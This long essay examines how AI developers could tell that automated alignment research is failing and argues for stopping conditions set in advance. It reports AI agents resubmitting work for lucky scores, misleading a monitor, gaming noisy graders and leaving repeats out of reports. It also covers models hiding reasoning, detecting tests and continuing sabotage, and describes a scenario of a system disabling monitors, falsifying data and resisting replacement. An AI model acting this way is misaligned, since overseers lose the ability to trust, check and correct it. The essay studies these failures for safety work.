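In the August experiment, one AI monitor checked the agents' code before each run, and another read the full record afterwards. They flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In ten, it built training data that copied the format of a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the monitor that approved its plans. Some runs involved more than one kind of cheating. The only cheating that reached the top three on a leaderboard was a lucky resubmission, and none became a reported result.

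A developer could easily use a cheating rate as a trigger, for example by stopping agent-run research if the rate passed 5% in any month. But the rate includes only the cheating that the monitor catches, so a falling rate could mean that agents are cheating less or that they are hiding it better. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to write down what it is doing, but warns that future models may not. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) treats the counts from its own cheating monitor as lower bounds.

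The rate also depends heavily on the task. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of tasks by default and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples. These figures come from different companies and measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the models. They suggest that agents behave worst when they are stuck, and alignment researchers will often give them problems they get stuck on. Lying is easy to count on an impossible task, because any claim of success is false, but it is harder to count in real research, where nobody knows in advance whether a problem has a solution.

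### Whether people can follow the work

Wen and colleagues could still understand the methods their agents invented, and checking those methods took far less time than thinking of them would have. They expect this to change if developers reward agents only for results. Three case studies by the alignment team at Arcadia Impact suggest that people already struggle to follow the steps agents take to reach a result.

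In each study, four to six Claude agents worked for around 16 hours and made a couple of hundred submissions. The first group had to teach a model made-up concepts without making it less coherent. Scores climbed steadily, and the researcher in charge, who knew the task well, reported that the run had gone smoothly. The team then looked at interviews in which it had paused each agent and asked about its goals. It found that one agent had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor, another was optimising directly against the test that was supposed to be held back, and a third had submitted more than ten near-copies in a row, hoping for a lucky score.

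The second group had to give a model a hidden behaviour that would survive further training. The scoring was accidentally so easy that the agents reached the maximum at once. With no higher score to reach, they invented harder tests and produced a correct and useful result. This was the best of the three runs, although the agents' descriptions of their work became so full of private jargon that people had trouble checking it.

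In the third study, agents had to collect evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions had taken over the AI safety community. Other AI models graded the drafts, and the agents soon found that the grades were noisy. They began resubmitting identical text to get a better grade. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. When people told them to try something new, the agents made slightly larger edits and then went back to resubmitting.

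The researcher's impressions could be wrong in either direction. In a repeat of the blog-post study, the researcher dismissed the whole run, but the interviews showed that some of the work was real, such as an agent's collection of data from a research forum. The team thinks people who ask an AI to analyse the records tend to look for what they expect to find. Three studies are too few to estimate a failure rate, and asking agents to argue for a fixed conclusion may have encouraged them to misbehave. Agents could also lie in the interviews. Still, if an expert's summary of a run can miss this much, a developer shouldn't base a trigger on such summaries alone.

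Agents' written reports can also be misleading. Epoch AI, a research group, gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that neither had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after allowing for its slower training, and Fable 5's method didn't improve performance. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, though they acknowledged in their reasoning that this would inflate the result. Fable 5's report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's left them out. Both reports also made old ideas sound new. This was capabilities research, but an alignment report with the same omissions could end up in a safety assessment.

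In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues published a more demanding test. They took the research questions behind two unpublished papers, gave an AI system six days and $3,000 of computing for each, and had the papers' own authors judge the results. The scores were 2 and 1 out of 6, according to 虎嗅网's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese reprint of an article from *Nature*. The system did the engineering well. It ran hundreds of experiments, identified its own fabrications and didn't game its scores. But it settled on a hypothesis too early, didn't go back when a method failed, and rated its own work too generously. The same weaknesses appeared when the researchers repeated the test with another model.

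The failure was plain here because the judges had already worked on the same questions. The method is therefore good for testing agents on solved problems but of little use on unsolved ones. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that the study's coauthors wrote down their predictions before the runs. A developer would be wise to do the same, because it is easy to decide after a bad result that everyone expected it.

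### Reading the model's reasoning

Many of these discoveries depended on reading a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. If a developer trains a model only on its results and not on this text, the model has no direct incentive to hide its plans there, and a monitor can read the text for signs of cheating or deception. One clear statement of intent to sabotage the research would be a good reason to stop. The lack of such a statement is reassuring only if the model needs to write its plans down and does so honestly.

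OpenAI chose monitoring its models' reasoning as its main way to check whether alignment training works. It once described that reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". In *An Alien Mind* (September 2026), its chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote that the company's ability to rely on this monitoring was "progressively diminishing". Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and software tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they have become much more capable without writing anything down.

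AISI has measured that last change. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, without written working GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and has no figures on how often it happens in ordinary use. The full study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), concludes that many properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

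A developer could treat this decline itself as a failure condition. For example, it might stop counting clean reasoning as evidence of safety once a model could solve hour-long problems without writing anything down. The limit would be hard to choose, because nobody knows how much written planning a model would need to sabotage a research project, and its performance in mathematics may be a poor guide.

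Pachocki thinks the problems can perhaps be overcome, for instance by also training monitors on a model's internal activity. AISI still finds monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. Outside evaluators have also begun to test how well developers monitor their own agents. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose extending this approach.

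### Models that suspect a test

Behavioural tests are informative only if the model would behave the same way outside them. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. OpenAI has found that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone within months from almost never noticing tests to noticing them nearly as often as American models.

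An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real situations but in only 1% of situations that it takes for tests, and suppose it spots 96% of tests. Its measured rate of misbehaviour would be

(0.96 × 1%) + (0.04 × 10%) ≈ 1.4%

which is about a seventh of the true rate. A developer with a 5% limit would see no reason to stop.

The 96% figure doesn't establish that anything like this is happening. A model can consider that it is being tested without believing it, or believe it without acting differently. It might also wonder about tests just as often in ordinary use, in which case its behaviour in tests could still be typical. To find out, researchers have to compare the same model's behaviour with and without a reason to suspect a test.

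*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports quick and tentative experiments that compared models' behaviour with and without a statement that they were being tested. Given a task with a tempting shortcut, Claude Fable 5.2 took it 34% of the time. When the instructions began by identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference, with rates of 57% and 53%. A large gap between the two conditions would be a sensible trigger for distrusting a model's other test results. A small gap is ambiguous, because it would also appear if the model already suspected a test in both conditions.

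Better tests can help show whether the strategy is failing. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes simulated research tasks that none of the models tested in April could reliably tell apart from real use. Such tests need regular updates as models improve.

This uncertainty affects the evidence on sabotage. In tests of earlier models, AISI found no model that sabotaged safety research unprompted. It also tested whether models would continue sabotage that was already under way. Claude Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time, Opus 4.6 3% of the time, and Opus 4.7 never. AISI warns that models' growing awareness of tests limits what such results can show. Opus 4.7 might be better aligned than the other two models, or it might just be more likely to recognize a test.

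### Testing the reviewers in advance

If people can't rely on signals during the research, they could test beforehand how much they are likely to miss. The essay *Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposes giving AI safety researchers faulty AI outputs, or a faulty model, without telling them what is wrong. If they miss fairly simple flaws, no one should expect them to catch subtle ones in the work of more capable agents. The test doesn't require a scheming AI or a theory of how alignment will work for superintelligence.

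The essay suggests that developers need to know what would count as failure before they hand research over to AI systems, because early successes could make people complacent. Unlike measuring a cheating rate, this kind of test can produce a result while people still do most of the research and can easily change the plan.

The author now thinks the proposed experiment mostly doesn't work in its current form and is no longer seriously working on it, although a similar approach might succeed. In the closest attempt so far, several teams investigated a model that other researchers had tampered with. Another option in the essay is to skip the experiment, assume that people are bad at spotting flaws, and start working on remedies.

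Even a well-designed test would need many planted flaws. Reviewers who normally miss about 14% of such flaws, or one in seven, would still have a 5% chance of finding all 20 in a test of 20, since (1 − 0.14)²⁰ ≈ 0.05. A perfect score would therefore be compatible with a miss rate that high. To rule out a miss rate above 1% with 95% confidence, reviewers would have to find about 300 flaws without missing any, which would take a lot of expert time.

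A bad result takes much less effort to obtain. If reviewers missed ten of the 20 flaws, the developer would know straight away that it couldn't rely on their approval.

### Which failures have a usable signal today

The signals are strongest for failures that a developer can count and weakest for those that depend on someone's judgement.

| Failure | Best available signal | Usable as a trigger now? |
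|---|---|---|
| Agents find no solution | No gain on a hidden benchmark by a set deadline | Yes, for known kinds of misbehaviour |
| Alignment falls behind capabilities | Known problems still unsolved when training of the next model is due to start | Partly |
| The developer neglects alignment | Share of agents' time and computing power spent on it | Yes, given a strict definition of alignment work |
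| Agents sabotage the research | A confirmed case in the agents' records or in a test | Yes, but a clean record proves little |
| Errors go undetected | Flaws that reviewers miss in planted-error tests | Not yet |

To see whether alignment is falling behind, a developer has to compare how fast alignment and capabilities are improving. METR could estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, but researchers have no agreed measure of alignment to compare with that estimate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant capabilities are also getting harder to measure. A developer could instead keep a list of known alignment problems and decide which ones must be fixed before the deadline. This is a cruder signal, but it doesn't require solving either measurement problem.

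Undetected errors are the hardest case. The experiments by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues exposed poor research because people knew what good work on the same question looked like. People judging a new alignment method or a verdict on the next model's safety may not have that comparison. Exercises that plant errors and test whether reviewers catch them could begin to provide evidence now. Reviewers' confidence is a poor substitute for a measured error rate, and until a developer runs these exercises, it has no such rate on which to base a trigger.

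## The demand for stopping conditions set in advance

Developers could start measuring their reviewers' error rates now, but nothing would oblige them to act on a bad result. Critics of automated alignment research argue that a company relying on future AI systems to do the work of making AI safe should commit in writing now to the conditions under which it would abandon that plan.

### Four years of the same question

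In 2022 OpenAI published a plan to build AI systems that would be better than people at alignment research. A few months later, one reader listed six things that would have to go right for the plan to work. The reader thought OpenAI had dealt adequately with building an AI assistant, but had not addressed how it would decide when to move on to a more powerful one.

The reader asked at what point OpenAI would slow down its capabilities research and which measurements would show that its alignment methods were working. They also asked who would decide, whether those people would consult anyone outside the company, and what would happen if a less careful competitor was only slightly behind. These questions cover the trigger, the evidence, the decision-maker and the action, but not the condition for resuming.

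OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023. In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, the commentator Mowshowitz praised the commitment of resources but wanted "more explicit reckoning with what would happen if the effort fails". Mowshowitz wrote that failure would be no disgrace, but asked what OpenAI would do if it knew it had no solution.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI developers, asked Leike, who was then co-leading the team, how he would know if he was failing. Leike replied that the team would measure progress on parts of its research programme, see how well the alignment of GPT-5 went, and watch how quickly the technology developed. Mowshowitz thought it would be fatal to judge the project by GPT-5. A method might work on a model too weak to get around it, then fail on a stronger one. Another might fail now only because today's models aren't capable enough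 to use it. Leike had named some evidence, but he hadn't specified how bad it would have to be to count as failure, or what OpenAI would do then.

In 2025 the researcher Simon Lermen took up the argument in a reply to the philosopher Will MacAskill, who had suggested that gradual AI progress could leave time to use AI for alignment. Lermen objected that gradual progress would be enough only if the AI systems were also good at alignment research during that time, people had clear objectives and ways to verify the results, and nobody else built dangerous AI first. Lermen also complained that supporters had not made their plans specific enough to criticize properly. One reader responded that critics should assume a company that had some lead time and was really trying to carry out the plan. Lermen partly agreed, but still wanted supporters to explain why they expected to have the time.

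Lermen asked for the plan's assumptions rather than a stopping condition, but an assumption is easy to turn into a stopping condition. For example, a developer that relies on being six months ahead of its rivals could promise to reconsider if its lead fell to two months.

AI companies had already adopted some rules of the form "if a model can do this, we will have that safeguard". A piece from the Carnegie Endowment (2024) calls the abilities that trigger these rules tripwires, and notes that most proposed tripwires came from companies that explained little about how they chose them. The critics want a rule triggered by the failure of the research meant to make the model safe, rather than by the model's abilities.

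In 2024, an international group of scientists, including Turing Award winners, proposed a red line on automation itself (discussed in Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025). Under it, no AI system should be able to improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. This would not prevent much by itself, because people can approve research they don't understand.

### Why decide beforehand

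People who have spent years on a plan can usually find a favourable way to read a bad result. Anthropic's risk reports show how much room for interpretation the evidence can leave. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report cited a survey of staff who used the model, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

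This doesn't require bad faith. METR acknowledges that much of the evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations. The example also counts partly against the critics, because Anthropic had a written threshold and people still disagreed about whether its models had crossed it. But the threshold gave METR something definite to disagree with.

People can treat the failure of automated alignment research as a reason to continue it. One reader of OpenAI's 2022 plan imagined a well-meaning researcher who has a model that doubles the speed of alignment research. The researcher decides to build a slightly larger one because it might make the research ten times faster and all the models so far have been safe. By this reasoning, the less progress today's agents make, the more the company needs the next ones. A deadline set in advance would make that argument harder to use.

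Commercial pressure is also likely to be greatest when the decision has to be made. By then the company may have paid for a new model and announced it to customers, and a rival may be about to release its own. The more a company depends on its agents, the more it also loses by stopping them. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives a rough idea of this dependence. If AI has doubled Anthropic's overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers' own work by far more, because progress also depends on computing power. Cotra estimates that algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, labour would have to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Good ideas also become harder to find, so Cotra guesses that the current speed-up in labour is about ten times, close to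 the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff informally report.

These figures are very uncertain, but they show why a promise to stop is easier to make early than to keep later. A company that switched off its agents now could immediately lose most of its research speed, whereas in 2022 it would have lost almost none.

The most serious reason to set stopping conditions in advance is that a developer may lose the ability to stop. Today a developer can go back to an earlier model, retrain the current one or pause. Lermen (2026) argues in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could resist correction and prevent its own replacement, which would remove all of these options.

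In Lermen's illustrative scenario, the system first disables the tools people use to monitor it. It then feeds them false data that makes capabilities appear to grow more slowly, and alignment to improve faster, than they really do. The developer could still end the danger by shutting down one data centre, if it had a reliable way to do so and knew that it should. Once the system has acquired money and rented computers elsewhere, people might have to shut down several large data centres, and later still they might have to cut the power supply.

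People would struggle to notice the false data because there would be far too much to read. Lermen estimates that 10,000 agents could write about a trillion tokens (roughly, words) a day, while 1,000 full-time reviewers could read about 100 million. People would therefore depend on AI-written summaries less than a ten-thousandth as long as the original text. They would probably also check less carefully after the first few rounds went well.

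Although the later stages of the scenario require abilities that current models lack, the case for an early trigger depends only on the first stage, because falsified data could keep the trigger from ever being met. The developer should therefore collect evidence for the stopping condition from people or systems that the agents can't influence, while that is still possible.

### How early is early enough

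A stopping condition works only if people can respond in time:

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time for which stopping remains possible

All four are in calendar time, counted from when the failure begins. Faster AI progress shortens the time on the right but does little to speed up a board meeting or an outside review. For example, at double the usual rate of progress, a six-month gap between safety reports covers a year of ordinary progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range for the current speed-up as about 1.3 to 3 times, so the gap could cover about 8 to 18 months of ordinary progress.

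Suppose a developer can still stop safely after a failure begins, as long as capabilities have since advanced by less than they ordinarily would in a year. It reports every six months, and needs one month to decide and another to wind the work down. If the failure begins just after a report, the response takes eight months.

| Pace of progress | Time for which stopping remains possible | Time to detect, decide and act | Reporting gap needed |
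|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12 months | 8 months | Under 10 months |
| Double | 6 months | 8 months | Under 4 months |
| Triple | 4 months | 8 months | Under 2 months |

The year in this example is invented, and nobody knows the true figure. The table also assumes a constant pace. Cotra writes that if acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. That would leave time for only two half-yearly reports.

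Detection delays are already long on this scale. METR published its view of Anthropic's July models on 5 November, nearly four months after the date its assessment covered. If progress ran at double speed, that delay would span about seven and a half months of ordinary progress, not counting any time to act. Detection may take longer in future, since Kinniment and colleagues find that the relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure.

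One way to save time is to act on forecasts. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI-driven acceleration that counts expected as well as observed progress. Cotra reports that in early November the company wrote in the filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In its amended filing of 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

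More frequent reports would not help if a model changed abruptly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. If a model became dangerous within a single training run, the developer would have needed to apply its stopping condition before the run began.

### Karnofsky's case against rigid commitments

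Holden Karnofsky opposes binding commitments, although he helped design them. In 2023 he worked with METR on the first responsible scaling policies, in which companies link levels of AI ability to the safeguards they require. He later joined Anthropic and spent about a year pressing it to drop its implied promise to pause unilaterally. Anthropic dropped the promise in early 2026, and Karnofsky defended the change in a personal capacity.

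One of Karnofsky's complaints was that the promise distorted Anthropic's assessments of risk. If the company had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its policy would have required it to pause or slow down alone. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result, but wanted to remove the pressure. This is a problem for the critics, who want standards set in advance to prevent favourable readings of the evidence, because the more a finding would hurt a company, the less its staff will want to reach it.

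The promise also made planning harder. People understood the higher thresholds to require protection against theft by state-backed hackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought its models might reach those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or doing something equally drastic. Staff could either try long shots that would probably waste resources or make small improvements and hope they wouldn't have to meet the standard soon. A more achievable goal had worked much better. The goal was to make Anthropic's models resist attempts to extract help with chemical and biological weapons, and many teams worked together to achieve it.

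Thresholds set years in advance can also turn out to be in the wrong place. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from such weapons was low. More than nine months later, after considerable work, including a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky once imagined a single threshold that a company would cross early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough to persuade governments to act. He now considers that a mistake. A company may spend a long time unable to show either that its models are safe or that they are dangerous.

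During that time, a company that paused alone might achieve little. Karnofsky expects some competitors would see an opportunity and find it easier to raise money and hire staff. The public might treat the pause as a false alarm and take the next warning less seriously. The leader in a race is also the most credible party to propose slowing down, and it may lose that position if it has already stopped. Karnofsky can imagine circumstances that would justify a lone pause, but has very little confidence that anyone can define them well enough for a binding promise.

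Others argue that failure might correct itself. If automated alignment research failed before AI systems could automate AI research as a whole, developers would have to put more effort into alignment. If it failed only well after that point, they would have had a margin of safety. Either way, they could learn from the failure without having committed to stopping conditions beforehand.

### The critics' answers

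One critic replied that AI firms have not learned from past failures, keep releasing systems that are predictably unsafe and easy to exploit, and have no serious plans to change how they deploy them. This is too sweeping, since OpenAI did pause some training after its agents attacked another company. But that failure was conspicuous and had an outside victim. Bowkis and colleagues worry most about undetected errors in safety assessments. Firms can't learn from these until someone finds them, so the hope that firms will correct their practices after a failure doesn't apply.

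Critics can respond to the problem of distorted assessments by proposing that someone outside the company make them. Much of the pressure Karnofsky describes existed because Anthropic was judging its own models and stood to lose from an unwelcome verdict. Clinical trials reduce this problem by giving the interim data to an independent committee. Karnofsky supports outside review but warns that it is hard to arrange. The company must give a third party sensitive information and the authority to criticize it in public, and it has little recourse if the criticism is unfair. Impartial reviewers are also scarce, partly because Anthropic's staff have many friends in AI safety and could become major donors to the nonprofits best placed to do the reviews.

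A stopping condition can also include an exception in case rivals are careless. METR's original 2023 proposal let a company continue if it believed that others' progress posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways to prevent them. The company would have to tell its staff, its board and the government that it was invoking the exception and that its own progress was no longer safe. Karnofsky now thinks tests reveal danger less clearly than the proposal assumed. Still, a company that could not stop because of its rivals could promise to make such a statement, and governments might find it useful.

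Karnofsky accepts that flexibility to do the right thing also allows a company to do nothing. In early 2026 he did not believe this sort of policy would cause any leading AI company to slow down significantly on its own. Critics could reasonably conclude that only law or a joint agreement would make the promise credible.

Karnofsky's objections are strongest against a promise to halt the whole company when a model reaches some distant level of ability, and weaker against a condition that a developer can test this year, that outsiders can judge, and that triggers only a limited action. Supporters of automated alignment research need not oppose such a condition. Carlsmith, for example, thinks developers have a real chance of automating the work safely, but that they must first learn to evaluate it adequately.

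### Three candidate conditions

The following conditions are illustrations, and the numbers in them are invented.

| Condition | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Outsiders hide 100 flaws in agent-written studies, and reviewers using their normal AI tools miss more than ten | The developer stops counting agent-run studies as evidence of safety until its reviewers pass a new test |
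| Failure to transfer | For at least three of ten known kinds of misbehaviour, the agents' methods keep less than half their gain on tests that outsiders write afterwards | Training of the next model waits while people and agents look for better methods |
| Outdated assessment | Capabilities have advanced by more than six months' ordinary progress since the last independently reviewed safety assessment | The developer trains no more capable model until reviewers complete a new assessment |

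The planted-error condition builds on the exercise that Bowkis and colleagues propose. It meets the critics' main demands, because a bad result is hard to explain away when the testers know where every flaw is, and the developer can run the test long before it has to decide about a new model. It also avoids some of Karnofsky's objections, because the threshold concerns what reviewers can do today rather than what a model might do in several years, and the developer could keep training while it improved its review process.

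A false alarm would still do harm, so the number of planted flaws matters. With only 20 flaws and the same 10% limit, reviewers who normally miss 5% of flaws would fail about 8% of the time, and reviewers who normally miss 20% would pass about 21% of the time. With 100 flaws, both figures fall to around 1%. Outsiders should plant the flaws, because a company that wanted to pass could choose ones that are easy to find.

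The transfer condition would detect agents that had learned to do well on particular tests without fixing the underlying misbehaviour. Anthropic's August experiment already kept some tests hidden from the agents and varied the benchmarks they could see. A method for reducing jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards, had to work against three ways of disguising a harmful request. The best methods all passed the experiment's low bar on the hidden tests, but they might have failed the stricter bar in the table.

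Karnofsky might like this condition because the target is ambitious but achievable. Critics would object that it covers only misbehaviour that people already know how to test for, and that a model might recognize the tests. One reader of Bowkis and colleagues' paper compared the problem to aviation in the 1980s and 1990s, when some aircraft flew into the ground while their autopilots worked exactly as specified. Human-factors researchers from outside the engineering teams had to point out that pilots could misunderstand what the automation was doing. A developer could similarly pass every transfer test while missing a problem that nobody had thought to include, so passing is not enough to justify going ahead, though failing is a good reason to wait.

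The outdated-assessment condition comes from the timing inequality. At double speed, the developer would need a new independent review every three months. METR's study of Anthropic took 11 weeks, so reviews of that length would leave only about two weeks between them. The developer would have to pay for nearly continuous review or slow down.

Karnofsky's worry about distorted judgement also applies here, because the company would have a reason to underestimate its own pace. With METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times, a new assessment could be due after anywhere from two to more than four and a half months. Using the fastest plausible estimate would leave less room for argument but put reviewers under more time pressure.

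An advantage of this condition is that nobody has to admit that alignment research has failed. The developer stops because it lacks a current assessment. This fits a principle Leike set out while at OpenAI that the burden of proof is always on showing that a new system is sufficiently aligned.

A company that adopted the transfer or outdated-assessment condition without its rivals would risk falling behind whenever the condition applied. It could adopt the planted-error condition on its own, because if it failed, it would lose the use of some evidence but would not have to halt training immediately. The planted-error condition is therefore the best one to start with, although it would slow down the next model only if the company also refused to proceed without a convincing safety assessment.

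## What developers' written plans say about failure

The main policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind contain rules, some of them strict, for adding safeguards, delaying a model or halting work. These nearly always take effect because a model has gained a new ability, something has gone wrong, or a competitor has acted in a certain way. None of the policies appears to contain anything like the planted-error condition, so a company could obey every rule while its automated alignment research was failing.

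### OpenAI's four-year deadline

In its first plan for automated alignment research, set out in August 2022, OpenAI acknowledged that the plan could fail if the least capable models that could help were already too dangerous to use before they were aligned. OpenAI would then get little help from its own systems. It did not say what it would do in that case.

The Superalignment announcement of July 2023 added a four-year deadline for solving the core technical problems and a budget of a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured so far. OpenAI warned that it might not succeed. The deadline gave outsiders a clear date for judging the effort, but OpenAI didn't say what would follow if it missed that date. When Leike was asked how he would know he was failing, he described what the team would measure but didn't say what it would do if the work was failing.

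OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, before its deadline, when its two leaders, Leike and Ilya Sutskever, left the company. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power. If he is right, the programme failed through neglect, which is the easiest kind of failure to measure. If OpenAI had promised to publish how much of the pledged fifth of its computing power the team received, and to delay its next model if the amount fell short, outsiders might have known about the neglect within months.

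OpenAI currently aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but this target includes no date by which the researcher should have made progress on alignment.

### OpenAI's rule on self-improvement

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last fully revised in April 2025, sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently minimized the risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

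OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement, among other abilities. A model reaches the High threshold when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches the Critical threshold when it can carry out AI research without people. Evidence of this would be either an agent that is better than human research scientists or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards.

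This is probably the firmest stopping condition that any of the three companies now has, with a numerical trigger, a definite action and a rough condition for resuming. However, it applies only once automation has succeeded. If agents doubled the pace of OpenAI's research while reviewers missed half the serious errors in the agents' alignment studies, the condition would not be met, because the speed-up would be far below fivefold and missed errors do not count towards the threshold.

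Under the framework, OpenAI may also relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change and judge that it would not add much to the overall risk.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign over OpenAI's restructuring, reports some evidence that this oversight is real. The board committee can require measures up to halting a release, and its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had twice formally requested a delay. But that power covers releases, and automated alignment research takes place inside the company, sometimes with unreleased models.

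### The unfinished rewrite

In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for the company's new safeguards. OpenAI's agents had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence suggested that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity.

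eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI considered its original framework, largely written in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack on their own. The company was willing to use more computing power for stronger controls. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

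The old thresholds stayed in use in the meantime. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. At the end of the month, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. For automated research, the most important question is whether the new framework keeps the duty to halt when self-improvement reaches Critical.

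OpenAI's second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, is written mainly for regulators. OpenAI (2026) published it in May to explain how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice, and added that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation". Under the second policy, staff estimate the severity and probability of certain harms before they deploy a model. One of those harms is loss of control, the closest of OpenAI's risk categories to misalignment. But the estimate is about a particular model, and it depends on the same alignment research whose reliability is in doubt.

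### Withholding scaling "as needed"

The clearest statement that OpenAI might slow down if alignment does not keep up comes from its chief scientist, Pachocki. He wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI would keep looking for technical solutions and would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", and he argued that wider measures were also necessary.

Researchers have no satisfactory theory of how a model's training carries over to new situations, and Pachocki doubts that they can develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. Until they have one, being able to test whether alignment methods work arguably matters more than the methods themselves. OpenAI's main test has been to read its models' reasoning, but this test is becoming less reliable. Pachocki therefore expects AI progress to be increasingly limited by how much people trust monitoring.

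A reader could turn this into a stopping condition, such as a rule that OpenAI will not train a larger model if its monitors catch fewer than 95% of planted misbehaviours. Pachocki doesn't propose a figure, and "as needed" leaves open who would judge the need. The essay also gives an ongoing reason to continue, because Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is that defenders will need them against dangerous AI. Pachocki warns against using that argument as an excuse for recklessness, but a company under pressure could still do so.

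Pachocki sees two options: strengthening alignment and monitoring as AI advances, or coordinating a slowdown until people have more confidence in them. He favours doing both, and wants the increasingly automated research process to concentrate on new alignment ideas and on building safety cases. OpenAI gives less priority to making its models better at research mathematics because it considers automated alignment research more urgent. *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, a commentary on Pachocki's essay, concludes that he is ultimately counting on automated alignment researchers.

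If so, withholding scaling gives automated research more time but does not replace it. The extra time would help if the research was sound but behind, though not if the agents' methods had flaws that nobody had noticed, because the agents would keep producing work with the same flaws. OpenAI would then need to use the time differently, such as by having people redo the most important studies.

### Safety cases before training continues

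Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". This rule would put the burden of proof on developers who want to continue training. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, is the stage at which models learn to pursue hard goals over many steps.

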